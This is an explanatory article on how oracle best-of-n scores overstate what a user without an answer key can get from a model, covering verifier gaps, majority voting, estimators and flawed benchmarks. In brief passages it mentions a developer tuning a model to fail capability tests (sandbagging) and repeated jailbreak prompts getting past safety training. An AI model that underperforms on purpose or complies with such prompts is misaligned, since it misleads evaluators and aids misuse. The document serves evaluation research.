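# Oracle best-of-n scores and the performance a real user or attacker can reach

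## What a best-of-n score assumes

Best-of-n scoring measures how well an AI model performs when it gets several tries at the same task. The evaluator runs the model n times on each task, marks every try against an answer key, and counts the task as solved if at least one try is correct. Researchers use the method for programming, mathematics and science questions, and companies and government bodies use it to test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The score is never lower than the score for a single try, and it is often far higher. But it assumes that somebody can tell the correct try from the others. The evaluator can do this with the answer key, which a person who brings a real problem to the model doesn't have.

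### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each drawn token is added to the text the model uses to compute the next probabilities, so one different draw near the beginning can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different conclusion. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same answer.

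In practice, a model's output can still vary at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this remaining variation to the load on the server. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), identical prompts at temperature 0 produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs with OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini and about 9% with Meta's llama3.1-8b. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text, though different wording does not always mean a different conclusion. The language benchmark paper *M-GATE* (2026)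 reports that certain reasoning models do not accept temperature 0 at all.

Best-of-n scoring depends on variation between tries, since ten identical answers are worth no more than one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives three sample problems on which a single try had a 90%, a 17% and a 0.5% chance of success. If the tries are independent, ten of them raise the 17% to about 84% and the 0.5% to about 5%. A hundred raise the 0.5% to 39%. The paper also found that the best temperature for one of its smaller models was 0.2 for one try and 0.8 for a hundred, because more varied tries are more likely to include a correct one.

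### Attempts, oracles, selectors and verifiers

An *attempt*, or sample, is one complete try by a model at a task, including every step if the model runs commands and edits files along the way. *Pass@1* is the share of tasks that a single attempt solves. *Pass@n* is the share of tasks that at least one of n attempts solves. Other names for it are pass@k, coverage and oracle best-of-n. An *oracle* is an imagined selector that always picks a correct attempt when there is one. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is the score such an oracle would get if it knew the tests in advance.

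A *selector* is any rule or person that picks one of n attempts without seeing the answer key. A *verifier* is a program, model or person that judges whether a single attempt is correct. A selector has to return an attempt even if all of them are bad, whereas a verifier may reject them all or accept several, in which case someone still has to choose. The most common selector is the *majority vote* (consensus@n), which returns the most frequent answer, even if fewer than half of the attempts gave it. A *reward model* is trained to give an output a numerical score for quality or correctness, and the selector then takes the attempt with the highest score. In *self-verification*, the model judges its own attempts.

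Suppose a model attempts each of 100 questions ten times. The first attempt is right on 40 questions, so pass@1 is 40%. At least one of the ten attempts is right on 80 questions, so pass@10 is 80%. A majority vote among the ten attempts gives the right answer on 50 questions, so the *selected score* is 50%. The selected score is the share of tasks solved when a named selector, here the majority vote, chooses the answer.

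The *verifier gap* is pass@n minus the selected score, here 80 − 50 = 30 percentage points. (Other names in the literature are generation-verification gap, identifiability gap and oracle gap.) On those 30 questions the model wrote down a correct answer and the vote passed it over. On another 20 questions none of the ten attempts was right, and no way of choosing could have helped. *Selection efficiency* measures how much of the possible gain the selector secured:

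selection efficiency = (selected score − pass@1) / (pass@n − pass@1) = (50 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 25%

An oracle has an efficiency of 100%. Picking one of the ten attempts at random scores about pass@1 on average, so its efficiency is about zero. Efficiency can also be negative. Chen and colleagues found that ranking programs by the total log-probability the model had assigned to them could do slightly worse than picking at random.

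For anyone who only chooses among the n attempts, a better selector can raise the score to pass@n but no higher. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) proves this by noting that, on any question, the chosen attempt can be correct only if the pool contains a correct attempt. This holds whether or not the attempts are independent. How far below pass@n a real person ends up is still an open question.

The invented figures are close to real ones. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and from each hundred attempts picked the one with the highest average log-probability per token. They were thinking of a programmer who uses the model for autocomplete, has no tests ready and wants to see only one suggestion. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's Llama 3.3 70B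 Instruct a hundred times per question on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The gaps and efficiencies below are calculated from the published scores with the formulas above.

| Test | Selector | Pass@1 | Selected score | Pass@n | Verifier gap | Selection efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, n = 10 | Majority vote | 40% | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 25% |
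| HumanEval, n = 100 (Chen and colleagues) | Highest average log-probability | 37.7% | 44.5% | 77.5% | 33.0 points | 17% |
| MATH500, n = 100 (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | Majority vote | 78.0% | 83.0% | 98.6% | 15.6 points | 24% |
| GPQA Diamond, n = 100 (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | Majority vote | 42.9% | 47.4% | 81.0% | 33.6 points | 12% |

Lucky guesses inflate the GPQA ceiling. On a question with four options, someone who knows nothing and guesses ten times has a 94% chance of picking the right answer at least once. Pass@n then counts the question as solved, although the guesser still doesn't know which answer is right.

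### The lock and the ten diagnoses

A man who has forgotten the code to a three-digit combination lock needs at most a thousand tries to open it. He loses a second or two on each wrong code, and the lock opens on the right one, so he needs no skill in judging codes. Pass@n correctly estimates what he can do here because the lock acts as the oracle.

Suppose a model gives a doctor ten different diagnoses of one illness, all fluent and consistent with the symptoms, and only one is correct. Nothing in the text shows which one, so the doctor may be no better off than before. To find out, the doctor must order laboratory tests, consult a specialist, or start a treatment and wait, and a wrong treatment may harm the patient. A best-of-ten score would still count the task as solved, because the evaluator already has the confirmed diagnosis and can use it to identify the correct answer.

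The two cases differ in their verifiers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three properties of a good verifier. Its acceptances must track the truth, it must take much less computation to run than producing an attempt, and it must hold up when a model is trained to get false claims past it. According to the paper, such verifiers exist today only in formal domains, namely proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games. That list seems too short for present purposes, because it leaves out password prompts, which distinguish right passwords from wrong ones very well.

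How much a weak verifier hurts performance depends on its *false-pass rate*, the share of wrong attempts it accepts. Suppose one of ten attempts at a task is correct, and the verifier always accepts it but also accepts each wrong attempt with an independent 20% probability. On average, 1.8 wrong attempts get through, and someone who picks at random among the accepted attempts has a 45% chance of picking the correct one. If only one attempt in a hundred is correct, that chance falls to about 5%. Rare successes are therefore the hardest to pick out, even though they raise pass@n as much as common ones do.

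The assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one has a long history outside AI. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects it with the psychology of memory, where recognising a name is easier than recalling it, and with the distinction in computer science between finding a solution and checking one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) calls it the working premise of best-of-n. The assumption often holds, but *The Future of Facts* cites work in which it proved fragile when the verifiers were imperfect, and a study that found models were better at producing answers than at checking them. A specialist with a laboratory may also be able to check an answer easily when the person typing the question cannot check it at all.

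### Why evaluators of dangerous capabilities want the maximum

Evaluators who test a model for dangerous abilities worry most about missing one. If the test understates what the model can do, the developer may release it without the safeguards it needs. Evaluators therefore practise *elicitation*, which means adjusting the prompts, tools and procedures around a model until it performs as well as it can. One standard technique, listed in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* by the British government's AI Security Institute, is to generate several candidate responses and choose the best.

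METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives three reasons for measuring the best performance a model can reach instead of its performance as it stands. Other people may later modify the model, perhaps after its developer publishes it or someone steals it. Even if nobody modifies it, users of a widely deployed model will try many different approaches. The developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. The second reason is a good argument for pass@n, because if thousands of people try, somebody will get the rare success, though that person may not notice it. METR also treats a high score that a lucky guess could produce as a warning sign about the task, whereas pass@n counts a lucky guess as a full success.

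Policy documents also focus on a model's maximum capability, usually with a particular kind of user in mind. The glossary of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, describes elicitation as working to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's requirement as elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers. The institute's review of developers' practice mentions pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns against assuming an adversary with unlimited resources in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Its later report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*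 (2025), gives the typical danger threshold as a model that helps people with "basic technical backgrounds" make CBRN weapons.

Picking the one sound protocol out of ten takes expertise, so an oracle score is a poor fit for threat actors with a basic technical background. It assumes the novice has some of the expertise whose absence was supposed to limit him. Developers do not always relate their elicitation methods to specific actors. The raters in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework half marks on this point because it listed prompting, fine-tuning and tool use without relating them to what any threat actor could do. The AI Security Institute comes closest to naming the difficulty when it notes that malicious actors differ in their expertise in writing effective prompts *and in assessing outputs*. Google DeepMind has tried to measure the expert's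 contribution with its "expert best-of-N" method, which *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* discusses. An expert guides the model towards rare behaviours, and the evaluators quantify that help.

### Three questions in one score

A best-of-n score invites the reader to treat three questions as one.

Pass@n measures whether a model can produce a success within n attempts, so the score means little unless n is stated. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) observe in *Large Language Monkeys* that a model that assigns every possible text a nonzero probability will solve every problem given unlimited attempts.

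**Can anyone recognise a correct attempt?** That depends on the best verifier that exists for the task. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem on MATH, a set of mathematics word problems, pass@n rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest improvement from majority voting or reward models was from 40.50% to 41.41%, so those methods missed nearly all of the extra successes. A mathematician could have recovered many of them, but only by reading thousands of solutions. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in software projects, the projects' own tests served as the verifier, and the share of faults repaired rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

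**Can this particular person recognise a correct answer within his limits?** This depends on what he knows, whom he can ask, and his *test budget*, the number of attempts he can try out in the world. In the example of the 100 questions, suppose that a trial shows conclusively whether an answer is correct, and that the person tries the answers in order of their votes. With one trial per question, he solves 50. If he can try every different answer, he solves 80, matching the oracle score. With three trials, he solves between 50 and 80, depending on how far down the ranking the correct answers are. The consequences of a failed trial matter as much as the number of trials. If a safe jams for good after three wrong codes, a list of a thousand codes that includes the right one is of very little use, even though the safe shows at once whether a code is right.

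## Measuring the score with a perfect selector

Running exactly ten attempts on each task gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of pass@10. Each task yields a single yes or no, and another ten attempts might reverse it.

### Estimating pass@k from a larger set of attempts

Chen and colleagues reduce the noise by running more attempts than the score calls for. They ran 200 per problem and calculated scores for up to 100. Let N be the number of attempts the evaluator runs on a task, c the number of correct ones among them, and k the number of attempts the score is about. The estimate for one task is

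pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. The evaluator works this out for every task and averages the results.

Suppose 2 of 20 attempts are correct and we want to estimate pass@5. There are 15,504 ways to choose five attempts out of 20, and 8,568 of them contain only wrong attempts. The estimate is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 44.7%.

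Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@5 by treating 2 out of 20 as a success rate of 10% and calculating 1 − 0.9⁵, which gives 41.0%, is biased. The 10% is itself an estimate. If the true rate is 10%, the true pass@5 is 41.0%, but a set of 20 attempts may contain no success, or one, or four. Averaged over all the sets that could occur, this method gives 37.8%. The formula with combinations gives 44.7% for two successes, 25% for one and 0% for none, and its average is exactly 41.0%.

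*Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on code written by AI agents, gives two conditions for the formula. The attempts must be independent draws from the same prompt, and N must be reasonably large compared with k. A user who reads a failed attempt and rewrites the prompt doesn't meet the first condition and may do better than the formula predicts.

A small sample can make retries look more valuable than they are, even when the successes are counted correctly. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game-building tasks (37.9%) on its first attempt, 17 (58.6%) within two attempts and 18 (62.1%) within three. But ten of the tasks succeeded all three times and eight succeeded once or twice, so the average success rate of a single attempt was between 43.7% and 52.9%. The first attempt was unlucky, and part of the apparent gain from retrying was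 a return to the average.

If none of the N attempts succeeds, the estimate is zero, but the true success rate may not be. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) cautions that unobserved successes "may be rare rather than impossible". A standard statistical rule gives an upper limit on the true rate of about 3/N with 95% confidence. After 10,000 failures, the success rate could therefore still be 0.03%, which matters if a million people try.

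### Why each task needs its own calculation

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, one with a 90% chance of success per attempt and the other with a 1% chance. Ten attempts almost certainly solve the first and have a 9.6% chance of solving the second, so pass@10 averages 54.8% across the two. Averaging the per-attempt rates first gives 45.5%, and ten attempts at that rate would succeed 99.8% of the time. That figure is too high because it treats the two tasks as equally difficult.

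Current models show the same error on a larger scale. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gave nine models four attempts at each of 69 long programming tasks. The last column below is calculated from the published single-attempt rates.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | Four attempts if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 55.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
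| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 34.7% |

The third column can't be predicted from the second. Argon is far behind Fable on one attempt but ahead of it on four, because its successes are spread over more tasks. All nine models failed every attempt at 38 of the tasks, so three more attempts didn't raise their scores on those tasks.

A spread of difficulty also makes the score climb slowly. On a single task with success rate p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. At a success rate of 50%, ten attempts leave about a 0.1% chance of failure. But if a benchmark's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the share of tasks left unsolved after k attempts is, on average, 1/(k + 1), which is about 9% after ten attempts, 1% after a hundred and 0.1% after a thousand. The easy tasks are solved early, so nearly all the tasks that remain unsolved have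 very low success rates.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how the average success rate rises with the number of attempts, k. Earlier studies had found that the negative logarithm of this average, which nearly equals the unsolved share when scores are high, falls as a power law, k to the power −b. Schaeffer and colleagues found that failure fell exponentially with k on each individual mathematics problem and on each prompt meant to get models past their safety training. They then proved that, under mild assumptions, the average follows a power law only if the density of single-attempt success rates, p, is proportional to p to the power b − 1 near zero. A smaller b means that more tasks are nearly impossible and progress is slower. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share. Where success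 rates were not concentrated near zero in this way, as with one small Llama model that complied with every harmful prompt within the attempt budget, the score rose faster than any power law.

An evaluator can use this to forecast pass@k for more attempts than they can run. The usual method fits a straight line to the scores on logarithmic axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a distribution to the success rates of individual tasks, which in simulations estimated b with roughly a tenth of the error. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also criticises the straight-line method and gets better forecasts by using more of the attempts on difficult problems. Any such forecast still depends on an assumed shape for success rates too low to observe, so it deserves less trust the further it extrapolates.

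### *Large Language Monkeys*

The study behind much of this work takes its title from the theorem that a monkey typing at random forever will eventually produce the works of Shakespeare. Brown and colleagues, at Stanford, Oxford and Google DeepMind, wanted to know how far repetition alone could take a model. They ran every attempt separately, with the same prompt, and relied on random sampling for variety. These were the main experiments:

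| Task set | Problems | Model | Attempts per problem | What marked the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school-level word problems | 128 | Llama-3 Instruct, 8B and 70B | 10,000 | Answer key |
| MATH, harder word problems | 128 | Llama-3 Instruct, 8B and 70B | 10,000 | Answer key |
| MiniF2F-MATH, formal proofs | 130 | Llama-3 Instruct, 8B and 70B | 10,000 | Lean 4 proof checker |
| CodeContests, competitive programming | 140 | Llama-3 Instruct, 8B and 70B | 10,000 | Test cases |
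| SWE-bench Lite, faults in real software | 300 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 250 | The projects' own tests |

Pass@k rose smoothly on all five task sets. On SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt was a whole session of reading and editing files, the DeepSeek model's score rose from 15.9% to 56%, above the 43% that the best system of the time solved with one attempt. On every task set, the weaker models with enough attempts beat a single attempt by GPT-4o, which was a leading model at the time.

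Some of the steepest gains came from very small models. Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests. The Pythia models still scored zero on CodeContests after 10,000 attempts, probably because they had seen little code in training.

Repeated attempts could also be cheap. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The comparison is fair for a programmer who already has tests that recognise a good repair. Anyone else would have to add the cost of examining five proposed repairs for each fault.

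GSM8K and MATH had no automatic checker apart from the answer key, so Brown and colleagues tried three selectors that a user could run: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. All three levelled off at around a hundred attempts. On MATH, pass@k for the 8B model rose to 98.44% while the best selector stayed near 41%, so the verifier gap grew from 42 percentage points at 100 attempts to 57 at 10,000. (These figures come from the final version of the paper, and earlier versions give others.) At 10,000 attempts, 126 of the 128 problems had at least one correct answer, and the best selector chose a correct one for 53. A majority vote can't select a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model didn't pick out such answers either.

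Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems and judged over 90% of it sound. Even on problems that the model got right at most a tenth of the time, 11 of the 12 solutions they could fairly judge followed valid steps. This was a small sample of school mathematics, but it suggests that the rare correct answers were not just flukes, and that the selectors missed signs of correctness that a careful reader could have seen.

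### What newer models have changed

The scores in *Large Language Monkeys* are now dated. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, which gets 78.0% on MATH500 with a single attempt. That is nearly twice the best selector's score on 10,000 attempts by the small Llama-3 model, although the problem sets differ. Users today get much better results from one attempt, and repeated attempts often add less.

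Part of the reason may be how developers now train models to reason. Training on worked solutions or rewarding correct answers raises pass@1, but it can lower pass@k at large k, so that a model without this training overtakes the trained one if both get enough attempts. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, looked for the cause in the training solutions. They trained two small models to find a path through a network in which the first step was a fork, with nothing to show which branch led to the target. As training went on, pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k at larger k rose and then fell. The models had become very confident in one branch, whether or not it was correct, so further attempts tended to repeat the same mistake. When the researchers wrote the same solutions backwards from the target, which removed the fork, the decline disappeared.

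Forcing more variety into the first words of the answer recovered some of the lost successes without retraining. Measuring pass@k with the default settings may therefore understate what a determined user could get out of the model.

A similar trade-off appears in *CWE-bench* (2026), where agents repair security weaknesses in code. GPT-6 Astra solved 138 of 250 tasks on all four attempts and another 44 on some of them, for a pass@4 of 72.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 132 on all four attempts and another 66 on some, for a pass@4 of 79.2%. Their single-attempt scores were within three points of each other. The benchmark doesn't establish why Astra is more consistent, but consistency helps a user who gets one try, and it leaves less room for a selector to improve the result.

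Extra attempts can also stop helping sooner than the older curves suggested. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 attempted a set of very hard mathematics problems 32 times. Its score rose from 29% to 46%, but the first doubling of attempts added 5.4 points and the last only 1.5. Epoch AI guessed that the score would level off below 50%. As a check, it ran a hundred more attempts on each of ten unsolved problems, and none succeeded. Epoch AI cautions that the model might still be able to solve them. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a thousand attempts, and all 132 attempts would fail 88% of the time. The estimate also applies only to GPT-5, not to later models.

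A person who can use several models can exceed the oracle best-of-n score of any one of them. On CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon each repaired between 193 and 198 tasks at least once, and together they repaired 226. But the person must then find the one good repair among twelve attempts instead of four.

### When the answer key is wrong

A perfect selector is only as accurate as the answer key or tests that define a correct attempt. In SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues found that 34 of the 300 problems (11.3%) had *flaky* tests, which can pass the same code on one run and fail it on the next. For 30 of these problems, the tests sometimes failed even the repair supplied with the benchmark. The tests also sometimes passed incorrect code. Some of the model's programs relied on the order of items in a Python set, which is not fixed, and passed only when the items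 came out in the expected order. Brown and colleagues ran the flaky tests 11 times and took the majority result. They also repeated the analysis without the 34 problems, and the trend stayed the same.

CodeContests had a different fault. Of the 122 problems that came with correct Python solutions, 35 had tests that rejected at least one of those solutions. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use numbers that the problem statement rules out, such as zero where it specifies a positive number. To pass such tests, a model has to solve the problem and also happen to produce the output they accept.

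If a grader randomly rejects half of all correct attempts, the measured success rate per attempt is half the true rate, and about twice as many attempts make up for it. Wrong acceptances add up as attempts increase. If a grader passes 1% of wrong attempts and the model can't do the task at all, there is still a 63% chance that the task counts as solved after 100 attempts, and a 92% chance after 250. A false-pass rate that hardly matters for pass@1 can therefore produce most of a pass@250 score, so evaluators who use many attempts should read a sample of the ones that passed.

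If the answer key is wrong, a good model may do worse than a poor one, however many attempts it gets. GSM8K includes a problem about a man's average loss at the races whose official answer is $3 because of an arithmetic error; the right answer is $3.50. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the official answer in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only GSM8K problem it failed to "solve". The smaller 8B model sometimes made a mistake that led to $3 and was marked correct. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues dropped the problem from *Monkey Business*, their public release of the attempts.

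Benchmarks for experts also contain faulty problems. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across all four tiers, together 42% of the original 350. When Epoch AI estimated GPT-5's ceiling eight months earlier, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for errors in 10%. Perhaps no correct answer would have earned a point on some of the problems that GPT-5 "could not solve".

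### Lucky guesses

Guessing inflates the score even when the answer key is correct. On a four-option question, a blind guess is wrong 75% of the time, so the chance that ten independent guesses include the right answer is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. With five guesses, it is about 76%.

With enough attempts, the score on a multiple-choice test stops distinguishing knowledge from guessing. Llama 3.3 70B covered 81.0% of the GPQA Diamond questions in a hundred attempts, but a hundred random guesses per question would cover practically all of them. The model scores lower than random guessing because it keeps repeating the same wrong answers. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons for this reason. FrontierMath avoids the problem by asking for answers that are almost impossible to guess, such as very large whole numbers.

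Questions without listed options can have the same flaw. In *Beyond Pass@k* (a different paper from the one on agents' code), Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) examined a set of probability problems with only 30 distinct answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100% after 8,192 attempts. Random guessing among those 30 values would reach 97% after 100 attempts.

Dragoi and colleagues use this to question the claim that reasoning training shrinks what a model can do. If a model's advantage at large k before training comes from more widely scattered answers, training may have removed lucky guesses without reducing ability. Their objection is strong for numerical answers drawn from a short list, but much weaker for programs and formal proofs, which are hard to get right by accident.

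One proposed stricter measure, *cover@τ*, is the share of tasks on which at least a proportion τ of the attempts is correct. Pass@k is a weighted average of cover@τ over all values of τ, and small values of τ get more of the weight as k grows. At k = 100, over 99% of the weight falls on values of τ below 5%, so pass@k mostly reflects whether a model can solve a task occasionally. Across five kinds of mathematics problem unlike those in training, the original Qwen model solved 14.9% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four fifths. The best version trained by reinforcement learning solved 33.6% and 23.3%.

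## Choosing by majority vote

Someone without an answer key can still take a majority vote. They run the model n times on the same question, extract the final answer from each attempt, group the answers that mean the same thing, and choose the answer with the largest group. This requires no knowledge of the subject, so anyone who can pay for n attempts can get the majority-vote score on questions with short answers. Developers who publish a consensus@32 score use the same procedure with 32 attempts.

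Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method as *self-consistency* in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had models reason in writing before answering, and on arithmetic questions a small program took the first number after "The answer is" as the vote. With 40 attempts per question, PaLM-540B, a large Google model, scored 74.4% on the school-level problems of GSM8K, against 56.5% for one attempt at temperature 0. They hypothesized that different sound lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different answers. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the attempt, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, no better than plain counting, because the adjusted probabilities were nearly equal.

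The procedure has changed little since. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) takes a majority vote over 16 attempts from open reasoning models on competition mathematics and ignores any attempt without a usable final answer. Grouping the answers is the awkward step, because a program has to recognise that 1/2, 0.5 and "one half" are the same. If it fails, the correct answer's votes are split between several groups, and a wrong answer that the model always writes the same way can win.

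### What the vote converges to

For a given question, let p(a) be the probability that a single attempt ends in answer a. The answer with the highest probability is the *mode*. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the vote converges to the mode as n grows, provided that no other answer is equally probable. This follows because, by the law of large numbers, the share of attempts that give each answer a approaches p(a). Once every share differs from its probability by less than half the gap between the two highest probabilities, the mode has the most votes.

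If the mode is correct, the vote's accuracy on that question therefore goes to 100%. If the mode is wrong, it goes to zero. Averaged over a set of tasks,

selected score → share of tasks on which the model's most common answer is correct

Bay and Yearick call this share the *modal ceiling*, and it doesn't depend on n. If the correct answer to a question is possible but isn't the mode, more attempts push pass@n towards 100% and the accuracy of the majority vote towards zero.

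How soon the vote settles depends on the margin m, the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. After n attempts, the chance that the runner-up has at least as many votes as the most likely answer is at most e^(−nm²/2), by a standard inequality for sums of independent draws. The number of attempts needed grows as 1/m². If the two answers together account for three quarters of the attempts, the most likely answer leads the runner-up with 98% probability after about 130 attempts when the margin is 15 points, and after about 30,000 when it is one point.

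### Two questions with the same pass@n

Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly in 30% of its attempts. On question A, it gives the same wrong answer in 45% of attempts and assorted wrong answers that hardly ever repeat in the other 25%. On question B, it gives each of fourteen wrong answers in 5% of attempts. The table shows the chance of success, with ties broken at random.

| Attempts | Pass@n, both questions | Vote on A (one wrong answer at 45%) | Vote on B (wrong answers at 5% each) |
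|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 29% | 68% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 13% | 98% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 4% | over 99.9% |

With 1,000 attempts, the vote on question A has less than one chance in a million of being right, and a single run of the model would be far more likely to give the correct answer. On question B the vote is almost sure to succeed, although 70% of the attempts are wrong. Pass@n is the same for both questions because it depends only on how often the correct answer appears, while the result of the vote also depends on how the errors are distributed.

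Li and Li (2026) prove a general version of this in *From Discovery to Decision*. Merging several wrong answers into one, with everything else unchanged, never raises the vote's accuracy. In their example, 30% of attempts again give the correct answer and 10% give no answer. A vote of 16 attempts is right 7.4% of the time when the remaining 60% all give the same wrong answer, and 88.7% of the time when they are spread evenly over 32 wrong answers.

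Majority voting suits multiple-choice questions poorly because wrong answers are more likely to coincide. With four options, every error is one of three wrong answers, and examiners write those answers to be tempting. When a question asks for a number, errors can spread over many more values.

A user can sometimes make a model's errors vary more between attempts. Li and Li asked a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to sort lists of 16 words, and reshuffled each list before every attempt. Shuffling left the accuracy of a single attempt about the same but raised the score of the 16-attempt vote from 57.4% to 78.5%. Many of the repeated mistakes apparently came from the order of the words. Shuffling the answer options helped much less on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and on the largest set of questions the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Reordering presumably doesn't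 help a model that has the facts wrong.

Mixing models can also produce a correct majority vote when each model's own vote is wrong. Suppose one model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and wrong answer X 60% of the time, while another gives the correct answer 40% of the time and wrong answer Y 60% of the time. If half the attempts come from each model, the correct answer wins with 40% of the votes, against 30% each for X and Y. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) found a small gain of this kind on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. With unlimited attempts, the estimated accuracy of majority voting was 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, 73.0% for Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, and 93.3% for a weighted mixture of the two. The improvement over the better model is one question out of 30.

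### How much the vote recovers

Bay and Yearick tested their account only on two sets of attempts that other researchers had released. One set contains 256 attempts by Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. The other, from *Large Language Monkeys*, contains up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The last two columns are calculated from Bay and Yearick's rounded scores.

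| Test and model | Attempts | Pass@1 | Vote | Pass@n | Verifier gap | Selection efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% | 43 points | 30% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% | 13 points | 43% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% | 3 points | 57% |

On MATH-500, the vote's accuracy had levelled off by about 64 attempts, while pass@n was still climbing. More than half of the attempts were correct on only 20% of the problems, yet the vote was right on 45%. In more than half of the vote's successes, therefore, the model was usually wrong, as in question B, but its wrong answers varied enough that the correct answer was still the most common.

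These models are small and now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would score. The limit applies to any model whose repeated attempts are independent draws from the same distribution, and the data support this assumption. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions on MATH-500 and found that a problem's success rate varied between sessions hardly more than it would by chance.

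A larger model can also have a wide gap between pass@n and majority-vote accuracy. Li and Li found that when Llama-3-70B's attempts at each of the MATH problems increased from 16 to 1,024, the share of problems it solved at least once rose from 80.0% to 95.2%, while its majority-vote accuracy stayed near 60%.

Bay and Yearick conclude that a few dozen attempts are enough for choosing an answer, which fits their data better than it fits newer models. Komiyama and colleagues collected at least 80 attempts per problem from 11 open models of up to about 32 billion parameters, and report that the vote improves as n grows, with a few exceptions. GPT-OSS-20B's vote was still improving between 10 and 100 attempts on all four of their test sets. The two findings are compatible, since a vote needs many attempts to settle questions where a model gives its top two answers about equally often.

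Majority voting can return a wrong answer even when a correct one is in the pool. In the 16-attempt experiments of Li and Li, this happened in 2% to 46% of the votes that had a correct answer available, depending on the model and the test. In 81% to 98% of these failures, the correct answer first appeared early enough to win, but a wrong answer kept collecting votes. Once the leader is ahead by more votes than there are attempts left, further attempts can't change the result. Stopping at that point reduced the number of attempts by 28% to 30%.

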